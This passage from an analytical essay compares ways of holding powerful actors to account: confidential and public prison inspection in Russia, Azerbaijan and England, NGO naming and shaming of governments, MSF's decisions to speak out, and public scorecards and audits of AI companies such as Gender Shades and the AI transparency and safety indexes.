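The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained bound by the anti-torture convention, which is open to non-members. In early 2024 the CPT wrote to Russia to ask what guarantees its delegates would have if they returned, and for information on the death in prison of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It received no constructive reply. In July it opened the Article 10(2) procedure and invited Russia to respond, but Russia did not.

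The CPT's *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024) contains almost nothing about conditions inside Russian prisons. The committee had received alarming information, but its method depends on first-hand inspection, so it would not judge the prisons without a visit. The ICRC is in much the same position when a government denies it access.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the public statement of the European Committee* (2024) denied that Russia had failed to cooperate and objected that it no longer had a member on the committee. The Council of Europe had refused to let Russia fill the seat, and Russia later gave this as its reason for leaving the convention, according to JURIST's *Russia withdraws from European Convention for the Prevention of Torture*. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. It has also not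 joined the United Nations treaty that allows prison inspections.

The CPT still holds 23 unpublished reports on Russia. It asked Russia to release them in 2024, and in 2026 the CPT's president said only that their secrecy was regrettable. The usual argument for confidentiality, that it protects access, is weak here because the CPT has no access left to protect. However, prisoners who spoke to delegates could be identifiable and still in custody, and other governments may cooperate less if they see the CPT break confidence with a state that has left. Neither reason obviously justifies withholding a twenty-year-old description of an overcrowded prison.

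### Azerbaijan: publication against the state's wishes

The CPT treated Azerbaijan differently. On its 2022 visit it found the same widespread police violence as in 2020. Two prisons had improved between the visits, which it took as evidence that the government could make progress when it wanted to. The CPT opened the procedure in July 2023. The government agreed to hold talks in Baku at the end of January 2024 but cancelled them four days beforehand, two days after the Parliamentary Assembly refused to accept the credentials of Azerbaijan's delegates.

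In April the committee proposed new talks and got no answer. It then announced a visit for 11 June. On 7 June Azerbaijan replied that it would give the delegates no access to places of detention, no private interviews and no meetings with ministers. Azerbaijan did not claim any of the convention's grounds for delay. The CPT's *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* (2024) called this an unprecedented breach, and the committee attached its full report on the 2022 visit without the government's consent.

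*Commentary by Aykhan Hajizada, Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2024) called the publication "unfair, unjustified, and legally questionable". The legal objection has some basis. The convention provides for publishing a visit report when the state asks, while Article 10(2) allows "a public statement on the matter" and does not mention attaching a whole report. The CPT justified its decision by the seriousness of the ill-treatment. The rest of the commentary is less impressive, because its assurances that Azerbaijan had always taken the recommendations into account and had received delegates at the highest level repeat almost word for word a Turkish reply to the CPT written after the 1996 statement.

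This time the Council of Europe followed up. In September 2024 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, discussed the case with the CPT, according to a European Union statement from the meeting carried in *EU is worried about latest arrests in Azerbaijan* (2024). A year later Azerbaijan let the delegates back in for a periodic visit of almost two weeks. In April 2026 the interior minister, whose police the CPT had accused of torture, met the CPT's president in Baku, according to the CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee holds high-level talks in Azerbaijan* (2026).

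So publishing without consent did not permanently end access, though defenders of confidentiality might have predicted that it would. It is harder to show that publication led the government to cooperate again. JAMnews' *Council of Europe’s Committee Against Torture arrives in Baku*, an opinion piece, interprets Azerbaijan's cooperation with the 2025 visit as a tactical attempt to ease international pressure at a time when the country also wanted its seats in the Assembly back. Renewed access also does not amount to reform. The reports on the 2020 and 2025 visits had not come out by mid-November 2026, so the public could not tell whether the police had stopped beating suspects.

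### The United Nations inspectors

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a 2002 United Nations treaty, has more than 90 member states. It created an international inspectorate, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, and requires each member state to set up a national one.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has 25 independent experts and much the same right of entry as the CPT. Its visit reports are confidential until the state asks for publication. If the state releases only part of a report, the Subcommittee may publish the rest, which makes selective quotation risky. Unlike the CPT, it cannot issue a critical public statement by itself. It has to ask the Committee against Torture, a separate UN body, which may decide by majority vote, after hearing the state, to make a statement or publish the report. The Subcommittee also publishes an annual report on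 its activities (UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, 2025).

The Subcommittee can also stop a visit and say so. In October 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda because officials had obstructed access to some places of detention and the confidentiality of some interviews. Its delegates also feared reprisals against people who had talked to them. Rwanda did not give the assurances the Subcommittee wanted, and in 2018 the Subcommittee ended the visit, the first time it had done so.

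Australia was the second such case. The federal government had ratified the protocol and cooperated, but the states run most of the country's prisons and hospitals. In October 2022 New South Wales and Queensland refused to let delegates into some of them. The Subcommittee suspended the visit and, with the dispute unresolved, ended it in February 2023. Queensland passed a law that year to give the Subcommittee access.

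When inspectors walk out, the public learns that the inspection has failed, but not what any detainee said. Walking out also prevents a government from claiming credit for a tour that missed the worst cells. But the detainees lose the visit, and the public learns only about the obstruction. The tactic probably works best on a government like Australia's, which minds being one of the few, along with Rwanda's, that inspectors have walked out on.

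Unlike a small international body, the national inspectorates (which the protocol calls national preventive mechanisms) can visit the same prison several times a year, and they know the country's language and law. The protocol obliges states to publish the inspectorates' annual reports, and the inspectorates may also publish reports on individual visits if national law allows.

Many of the national bodies began badly short of resources. By October 2010, according to Gardetto, 28 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified the protocol and 21 had a national body. Most of these were existing ombudsman offices, whose lawyers were used to handling complaints after the event and often had no doctors to work with. Gardetto cited Manfred Nowak, then the UN's expert on torture, who thought that most countries provided far too little money and that the bodies were often not independent enough.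 These figures are old, but the CPT reported that a number of oversight mechanisms had become less effective during 2025.

### Open publication in England and Wales

Britain gave the job of national preventive mechanism to 21 bodies, most of which already existed. One of them, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons, combines a legal right of entry with routine public reporting. Since 1982, its chief inspector has had a statutory duty to inspect prisons in England and Wales and report on the treatment of prisoners. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced and survey prisoners in confidence. They then grade the prison on safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release, and publish the report even if ministers object.

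The inspectorate publishes its findings but keeps its sources confidential. A reader learns that a third of the prisoners on a wing feel unsafe, for example, but not which prisoners said so. The ICRC and the CPT defend secrecy partly as a way to protect the people who talk to them, but the English practice shows that an inspector can often protect those people and still publish the conclusions. This is easier with a survey of several hundred prisoners than with an account of torture that only one man could have given.

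The arrangement also depends on the government's tolerance. The Ministry of Justice funds the inspectorate and is responsible for the prisons, and ministers choose the chief inspector. Chief inspectors have still embarrassed ministers, but an elected government in a country with a free press has more difficulty punishing them than many other governments would.

For years prisons could ignore published recommendations. In 2017 Peter Clarke, then chief inspector, reported that recommendations prisons had failed to carry out outnumbered those they had fully carried out for the first time. That November the inspectorate and the ministry agreed on the Urgent Notification, a faster procedure than the ordinary inspection report, which takes months to appear. If an inspection reveals serious problems, the chief inspector may write to the Justice Secretary within seven days and publish the letter.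 The Justice Secretary must then publish an action plan within 28 days.

Clarke used the procedure in August 2018 for Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S ran under a government contract. Inspectors found that prisoners were taking drugs openly and that some staff had locked themselves in their offices. During the inspection, somebody set fire to cars in the staff car park. In his letter, Clarke blamed inertia in the company and among the officials who were supposed to monitor its contract.

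Clarke wrote on 16 August, and four days later the government announced that it was taking over the prison. It installed a new governor, brought in experienced officers and moved out about 300 prisoners. G4S lost the contract permanently in 2019, and inspectors who returned in 2023 found the prison much improved.

The Birmingham prison case is unusually good evidence for public reporting, because the ministry already had its own monitors inside, who could walk round the wings and report to it privately, and conditions collapsed anyway. Once the chief inspector was about to report publicly, the government acted within days. It also had an easy remedy, since it could take the prison away from the contractor running it.

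Other prisons have done worse. Exeter received Urgent Notifications in 2018 and 2022, and Bedford in 2018 and 2023. The state ran both prisons, so there was no company to replace. The procedure can force a minister to publish a plan, but it cannot supply experienced officers or reduce the number of people the courts send to prison.

### Does monitoring reduce torture?

Individual cases like these can't show how much inspection matters in general. *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (Carver and Handley, 2016) is the most ambitious attempt to find out. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which Gautier founded, commissioned the study. It covers about 30 years in 16 countries, including Norway, Britain, Turkey, Georgia, Ethiopia, India and Chile.

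Researchers recorded which preventive measures each country had in each year. They treated law and practice separately, because police may ignore a legal right, such as the right to see a lawyer. They sorted the measures into four groups: safeguards in detention, investigation and prosecution of torturers, monitoring of places of detention, and bodies that handle complaints.

Carver and Handley gave each country a yearly torture score based on how frequent, severe and geographically widespread torture was. They then tested statistically which measures were associated with lower scores, accounting for political conditions, and used the country histories to judge whether those associations made sense.

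Detention safeguards had the strongest association with less torture. These include telling family about an arrest, prompt access to a lawyer and an independent medical examination. Keeping people out of unofficial places of detention also mattered. Prosecuting torturers came second. Monitoring came third but still had a measurable effect, and it worked best when monitors could arrive unannounced and interview detainees in private. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect. In every group of measures, practice mattered much more than law.

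The third-place ranking may understate inspectors' influence. For decades the CPT has urged governments to adopt three basic safeguards: access to a lawyer, access to a doctor and notification of a relative. It reports that most European countries now have laws on access to a lawyer and, in most cases, on notifying someone, although police apply them unevenly and access to a doctor lags behind. If a government introduces a safeguard because an inspector kept asking for it, any benefit is counted under the safeguard rather than under inspection. The same problem affects prosecution, which may rely on evidence that monitors found.

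The torture score is also imperfect because active monitors bring abuse to light, so a well-inspected country can appear to have more torture than one where nobody looks. The researchers tried to correct for this by assessing what had probably happened instead of counting reports, but that required a good deal of judgment. Sixteen countries are also a small sample, and nobody assigned inspectors to them at random. A government that is already giving up torture may be more willing to admit inspectors.

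The national preventive mechanisms were still very new when the study's period ended in 2014, because the UN protocol came into force only in 2006. The ranking also puts all monitoring in one group, so it can't show whether the CPT would prevent more torture by publishing everything, as the English inspectorate does, or whether the inspectorate would achieve more by reporting in private.

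## Naming and shaming of governments

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch usually have to investigate a government without its help. Amnesty began in London in 1961 as a letter-writing campaign for people imprisoned for their opinions. Human Rights Watch grew out of a New York group founded in 1978 to monitor whether the Soviet bloc was keeping its human rights promises. Some governments let researchers from these organisations into the country, and a few have let them into a prison, but neither organisation has anything like the CPT's right of entry.

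Groups like Human Rights Watch get most of their testimony from people beyond the government's reach, such as refugees and released prisoners, or from relatives, lawyers and activists who take a risk by talking. In 2004, while Sudan's army and allied militias were burning villages in the western region of Darfur, Human Rights Watch took statements from survivors who had fled to Chad. Its researchers compare accounts from people who have not spoken to each other, but they can't interview anyone still in detention.

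### How publicity turns into pressure

A report affects a government only when others react to it. Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost thirty years, thought the best audience was the public in the country where the abuse was happening, according to *Canadian Lawyer*. Foreign publics are worth reaching if their governments give aid to that country or trade with it.

People in a repressive country may need a foreign organisation to tell them what their own police are doing, because most of them never see an interrogation and their newspapers do not describe what happens there. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012), in *Makers and Shapers*, argue that worsening abuse lowers citizens' opinion of their government's record only if they also have information about the abuse, which campaigners provide.

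Publicity about a government's abuses seems to influence how other governments respond. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that campaigners made sanctions against repressive governments more likely, mainly by producing information and less by strengthening local groups. *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2014) found that shaming also made military intervention more likely in non-Western countries between 1990 and 2005. Neither result shows that the victims were better off, since sanctions and military intervention can hurt the people they are meant to help.

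Public reporting can also lead to court action, though more slowly. Reports from Darfur by campaigners and journalists helped bring about a United Nations inquiry, and in March 2005 the Security Council referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Four years later the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president. The warrant had consequences for aid workers, which are described below.

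### What governments did after the criticism

Hafner-Burton ran the first global statistical test of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She measured publicity from Amnesty's press releases and background reports, human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Each country got a yearly score from 0 to 3 for how many of these sources had criticised it. She then looked at how its government behaved a year later, allowing for the government's earlier behaviour and for the country's wealth, population, wars and treaties, and whether it was a democracy.

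The publicity score had no statistically significant effect on political terror, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. When Hafner-Burton separated the types of abuse, each additional source of criticism predicted a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2. These effects are small, since even condemnation by all three sources would predict a rise in torture of only about 0.14. Political rights, such as fair elections, tended to improve after criticism, but this result was not significant in her main model and appeared only in some alternative ones.

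She offers two explanations for why elections might improve while torture continues. A government may be able to pass an electoral law but unable to control its police or a militia. Or it may make a visible concession to foreign critics and then terrorise voters to cancel out the concession's effect.

Hafner-Burton found examples of both explanations in Nigeria. In the 1990s General Sani Abacha's government jailed and killed its opponents, and in 1995 it hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa despite pressure from America and Europe. Abacha disliked the bad publicity enough to issue a video and a book defending the country's image. He also held local elections, but his forces frightened people away from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, had some intention of reforming and opened investigations into past abuses, but he could not stop the ethnic and local fighting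 that killed almost 1,000 people within months. Her statistics cannot show which explanation is more common.

Other researchers have found better results under particular conditions. In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) used data on criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, not just Amnesty. They found that shaming was not enough by itself, but that governments improved when it coincided with the presence of human rights groups inside the country, or with pressure from other states, organisations or individuals. This fits how publicity is supposed to work, since a local group can take a case to court or organise a protest long after the foreign press has lost interest. But a government that tolerates local human rights groups may already be more willing to reform.

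The type of government also matters. Hendrix and Wong (2012) found that naming and shaming was associated with improvement in autocracies, but with no change or deterioration in democracies and in regimes that mix the two. Perhaps people in a country without a free press learn something new from an outside report, while voters in a democracy have often heard the accusations already. Hafner-Burton had earlier found no clear difference between democracies and other states.

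Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, tested whether publicity reduces mass killing that a government is already carrying out. He examined genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) between 1976 and 2008, ranked them by severity, and estimated whether publicity changed the odds of a case moving to a higher or lower rank. Criticism from Amnesty, the Northern media and the UN Commission on Human Rights was associated with less severe killing.

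Shaming may reduce only some kinds of killing. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which it helped in politicides but not where killers chose their victims by identity. In a hypothetical politicide, the chance that the killing would decline rose from 63% to 66.5% with a single Amnesty report. If the effect is real, it would be well worth the cost of a report, but it is too small for potential victims to rely on.

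Reviews of the whole field reach cautious conclusions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reports mixed findings on whether the tactic helps prevent mass atrocities and limited evidence on what makes it work. Snyder (2019) argues that social science gives at best tenuous support for relying on shame. One of his examples is the outcry over the first Trump administration's policy of separating asylum-seekers from their children, which he thinks achieved little. This example fits his argument poorly, because President Trump signed an order to end routine separations in June 2018, at the height of the outcry, though the separations did not stop completely.

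### Friends and rivals as critics

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to who does the shaming. In her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), she argues that governments listen to criticism from allies and often turn criticism from rivals to their own advantage.

Her main evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure in which governments take turns publicly examining one another's human rights records. Each government receives recommendations from the others and says which it accepts. An earlier article, *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018), analysed all 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and graded each by how much it demanded. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, which might contain only praise or a request to share good practice,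 compared with 56% of those that called for a definite change in behaviour.

Terman and Voeten measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted in the UN General Assembly. A government was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the reviewing country was one standard deviation closer to it, and eight points more likely for the most demanding recommendations. These estimates control for the recommendation's subject and grade, and for stable differences between countries. Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from states that sold them arms.

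However, states prefer not to criticise their friends. Terman told UChicago News that shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to help. In Tunisia's 2008 review, 64 states spoke and more than 50 of them congratulated it on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, a popular uprising drove out Tunisia's authoritarian president.

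A government risks little by criticizing a rival, and the rival can easily dismiss the criticism as hostile propaganda. Such criticism can also make compliance politically harder, because the rival's leaders do not want to appear to obey an enemy. In a review of Terman's book, Keen (2025), a scholar of famine and war, highlights its account of Iran, where foreign condemnation led officials to defend the law on stoning as part of the country's religious identity. Terman also ran survey experiments in the United States and found that criticism of the country made Americans less willing to campaign for the rights in question.

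Her Ugandan example is weaker. In 2014, President Obama publicly threatened Uganda over a bill against homosexuality, and the journalist Andrew Mwenda thought this was why President Museveni signed it. Mwenda may be right, but Museveni had other reasons to sign, since parliament had already passed the bill and it was popular.

Terman suggests that Saudi Arabia released some political dissidents in response to American criticism after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. She thinks more reforms would have followed if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure.

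Conley Tyler (2026), in *The shamer's dilemma*, applied the argument to Australia, whose foreign minister issued 22 statements in 2025 condemning human rights violations. By this reasoning, the statements on Israel and Thailand were more likely to do some good than those on Iran and Russia. Conley Tyler suggests that Australia might ask governments friendly to an offender to speak instead. It could also set up an independent body to report every year on friendly and hostile countries alike, so that ministers would not have to choose which ones to criticize.

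The UN data record what governments accepted, not what they did afterwards, a limitation Terman and Voeten acknowledge. A government can accept an ally's recommendation as a courtesy and then ignore it. Allies may also phrase demands more politely in ways too subtle for a three-point scale to capture. The data cover only criticism by states, so they do not show whether Iranian officials treat Amnesty as an independent critic or as one more Western opponent.

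The procedure also depends on governments taking part. All 193 UN members had gone through it at least three times when the United States refused to take part in its own review in November 2025, according to *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). UPR Info (2026), the non-profit group that collected Terman and Voeten's data, proposed barring governments that have not completed their own review from taking part in other countries' reviews. It also wanted campaigners to be able to keep submitting evidence, but did not think a review could go ahead without the government concerned. Amnesty, by contrast, can publish on a country without its government's participation.

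### Why it is hard to show what shaming caused

Terrible abuses attract publicity, so simply comparing shamed governments with others would make shaming look harmful even if it did some good. Powerful and prominent countries also attract publicity. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in Hafner-Burton's data. Only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among Amnesty's ten most frequent targets, which also included Britain and the United States.

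Hafner-Burton's main defence was to compare each government with its own recent record. She also used instrumental variables, which should affect how much criticism a country receives but have no other influence on repression. For terror, she chose the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN votes it missed. These predicted criticism too weakly to give reliable estimates, and she urged particular caution with the results. The size of the armed forces is also a strange choice, because soldiers carry out a good deal of repression.

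Better reporting can also distort the scores, a problem Carver and Handley faced with their torture scores too. Hafner-Burton's terror scores come from researchers who read the US State Department's annual human rights reports and graded each country. If Amnesty's publicity leads an embassy to ask more questions, the country's score may get worse without any increase in torture. This could explain the small rise in torture that Hafner-Burton found.

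The political scientist Christopher Fariss tried to correct for this with a measure that allows the standard behind the reports to become stricter over time. On his estimates, respect for human rights has improved in recent decades, although the raw scores show little progress. Terman and Voeten used his measure to compare the records of reviewers and the countries under review.

Krain avoided some of the selection problem by studying only mass killings that were already under way, which kept peaceful countries out of the comparison. But killing probably gets the most attention at its worst point, after which it can only stay level or decline, so some of the decline he attributes to publicity might have happened anyway. Murdie and Davis could test combinations of pressures with their data, but they could not randomly assign local human rights groups to countries.

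Yearly data are also too coarse to separate the different ways in which publicity might affect a conflict, as *Human rights "naming & shaming" and civil war violence* (2012) concluded. If there is a massacre in March, a report in May and a ceasefire in June, all three go into a single entry for the year, which doesn't show their order.

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the criticism. Hafner-Burton accepts that some governments may have used more terror after being shamed, but less than they would have otherwise, and gives the Israeli army's restraint during a Palestinian uprising as a possible example. Her results are therefore a good reason to doubt that publicity generally stops torture, but only weak evidence that it causes more.

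### Médecins Sans Frontières and the cost of speaking

Speaking out is much riskier for a medical charity than for a campaigning organisation. If a government bars them, the charity can no longer treat its patients there, while the campaigning organisation loses some evidence.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) traces its practice of speaking publicly about what its staff witness to a dispute over whether aid doctors should stay silent. In 1968 Bernard Kouchner and other French doctors worked for the Red Cross in Biafra, a region that had seceded from Nigeria and was starving under a Nigerian blockade. They had promised not to talk about what they saw. Kouchner and a colleague, Max Récamier, broke that promise after they came home by describing the famine in *Le Monde*. In 1971 they helped to found MSF.

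MSF's first charter told its members not to comment publicly on events in the countries where they worked, and the organisation became outspoken only later. Kouchner accused Nigeria of genocide, a charge that Biafra's leaders were promoting to win foreign support, but the extermination they had predicted did not happen after Biafra surrendered in 1970. The doctors saw real starvation at first hand, but this did not make them better able to judge what the Nigerian government intended.

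In 1985 the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) publicly accused the Ethiopian government of using famine relief to help move people by force from the north to the south, and said that many were dying on the way. The government expelled the section that December. Most other aid agencies kept quiet and stayed. Early in 1986, when Western donors were also objecting, Ethiopia paused the resettlement, but later restarted it.

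In March 2005 MSF's Dutch section published a report on almost 500 women and girls whom its doctors had treated after rape in Darfur over about four and a half months. Sudan responded by arresting two of the section's senior staff and accusing them of publishing false information. MSF refused to hand over medical records that could have identified the patients, and Sudan dropped the charges within weeks.

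The far bigger blow came on 4 March 2009, when the International Criminal Court issued its arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Sudan immediately began expelling foreign aid groups. It expelled 13, including Oxfam, CARE, Save the Children and the Dutch and French sections of MSF, and shut down three Sudanese groups. Sudan accused the groups of passing evidence to the court, which they denied. The groups employed about 40% of the aid workers in Darfur. The United Nations warned that more than a million people could lose their food aid and about 1.5 million their health care.

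Sudanese ministries and the remaining agencies filled some of the gaps. As far as anyone could tell, the mass deaths that many feared did not follow, but the expelled groups had also collected much of the information about health and hunger, so a rise in deaths would have been harder to detect. Care for rape survivors suffered badly because few of the organisations that stayed were willing or able to take it over.

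The expulsions are weak evidence that aid groups should keep quiet, though they are often cited for that purpose. The immediate cause was a court's decision to issue a warrant, rather than a charity's report. Sudan expelled MSF's French section even though it had publicly rejected the claim that Sudan was committing genocide in Darfur. Many of the other expelled groups mostly supplied food, water and medical care. Discretion may improve a charity's chances of staying, but it did not protect these groups once the government wanted to punish someone for the warrant.

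MSF and its defenders also argue that silence can harm people and make an aid agency part of the abuse. MSF believed this was happening in Ethiopia, where officials used food to draw people into the resettlement programme. Keen, who studied the Sudanese famine of the late 1980s in detail, concludes that reluctance to shame the government did great damage. He found that public exposure, when it finally came, helped to end the famine and to improve aid workers' access to the south in the following decade. He also thinks that Western governments became partly complicit in Sri Lanka's assault on the Tamil Tigers and Tamil civilians in 2008 and 2009 through their attempts to engage with the country.

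Keen's Sudanese case is good evidence that publicity can increase access, but it helped that Sudan in the 1980s was still a tentative ally of the West, so its critics had aid and diplomatic support to withhold. Keen notes that Sudan later turned towards the Middle East, partly in reaction to the exposure, and that Western governments lost influence in Sudan as a result. By 2009 they had little to threaten Bashir with, and he stayed in power for another ten years.

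## Public scorecards and outside audits of AI companies

Outsiders who want to report publicly on an AI company have an advantage over human rights researchers, because the company sells access to its systems. Anyone with a customer account can test a system, count its mistakes and publish the results.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++), that judge from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of two standard collections of face photographs, according to Gizmodo, so a program could misclassify many of them and still look accurate. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from photographs of members of parliament. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), found that all three programs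 did worst on darker-skinned women.

On 19 December 2017, the auditors warned the companies privately by sending each of them the paper with the company names left out. The names became public in February 2018, first in the *New York Times*. Computer security researchers often handle software flaws this way, telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a set period even if the flaw is still there.

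In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
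| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

These results do not show that naming a company made its product better, or that the unnamed companies did nothing. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers added Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the two were not a random comparison group. Kairos already knew about the problem and still had a high error rate, perhaps because nobody had named it or because it had less money to spend on a fix.

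The change at the three named companies is better evidence. All three released new versions within about seven months, and errors fell most for the group the auditors had highlighted. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Few studies of publicly shamed governments connect a criticism to a response this closely, and some found slightly more abuse after the criticism.

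The repair was narrow, though. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers its program was at least 99% confident about. To get more varied training photographs, IBM collected pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them.

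In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. Campaigners and legislators had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, but the announcements came during nationwide protests over racism and policing, which were probably the more immediate cause.

### How the two main indexes work

Very few safety practices at a frontier developer are as easy to measure as an error rate. Public scorecards mostly assess documents instead.

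The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities began in 2023, measures only what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Companies may submit a report on themselves. If an important company declines, the researchers compile one from public documents. Two researchers score each answer separately, and the company then has a week to respond.

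The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest in 2025 with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 test was harder, with only nine questions unchanged, which explains part of the decline in the average. But some companies also disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider for the model scored in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

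The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gives AI companies letter grades for safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

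| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

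The companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine failed, and none scored above a D+. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or a split between Bs and Ds.

Letter grades are at least easy to publicise. In the *Fortune* article *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) treated the previous edition as an unflattering report card for every company. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the first edition was not meant "to shame anybody", though it gave Meta an F.

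### Have the scores changed anything?

The Transparency Index has led companies to publish more information. In 2024, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of the index's questions. In 2025, the researchers asked how companies protect their models from theft. An earlier review had found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to guard against such theft had published nothing about their precautions by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now describe their precautions, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures.

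Those effects are real, but they concern what companies say about their security rather than how good it is. They also may not last, since the average score fell so much in a year.

Safety practices that changed because of a Future of Life Institute grade are harder to find. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, and the panel noted that its safety framework had become more detailed. But the European Union and several American states were introducing legal requirements at the same time, which gave Meta a stronger reason to write a more detailed one. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios led its coverage of the index with this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The publicity came after the companies had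 changed their promises, and Anthropic kept its C+ and first place.

This difference from *Gender Shades* probably has a lot to do with customers. A business that buys face analysis software cares how often it is wrong and can switch to a competitor, but very few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's whistleblower policy. The Transparency Index has some evidence for this explanation. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the model's risks and want to know what they are. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

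### Scoring what companies choose to publish

A company can do well on the Transparency Index by candidly describing mediocre practices, or do badly because it keeps its precautions secret. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade the practices themselves, but it also depends on what companies disclose. It admits that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

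Some of its indicators are also odd measures of safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still test its models carefully.

Companies can also stop cooperating. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. In 2026 xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, and its grade fell to an F. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Answering may raise a grade by giving the panel more evidence, or companies with more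 to show may be more willing to answer.

Failing to submit a report does not always hurt a company's reputation, because having no score is better publicity than a low one like xAI's 14. The Stanford team wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted one, but it did not score Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia after they declined.

### What the companies object to

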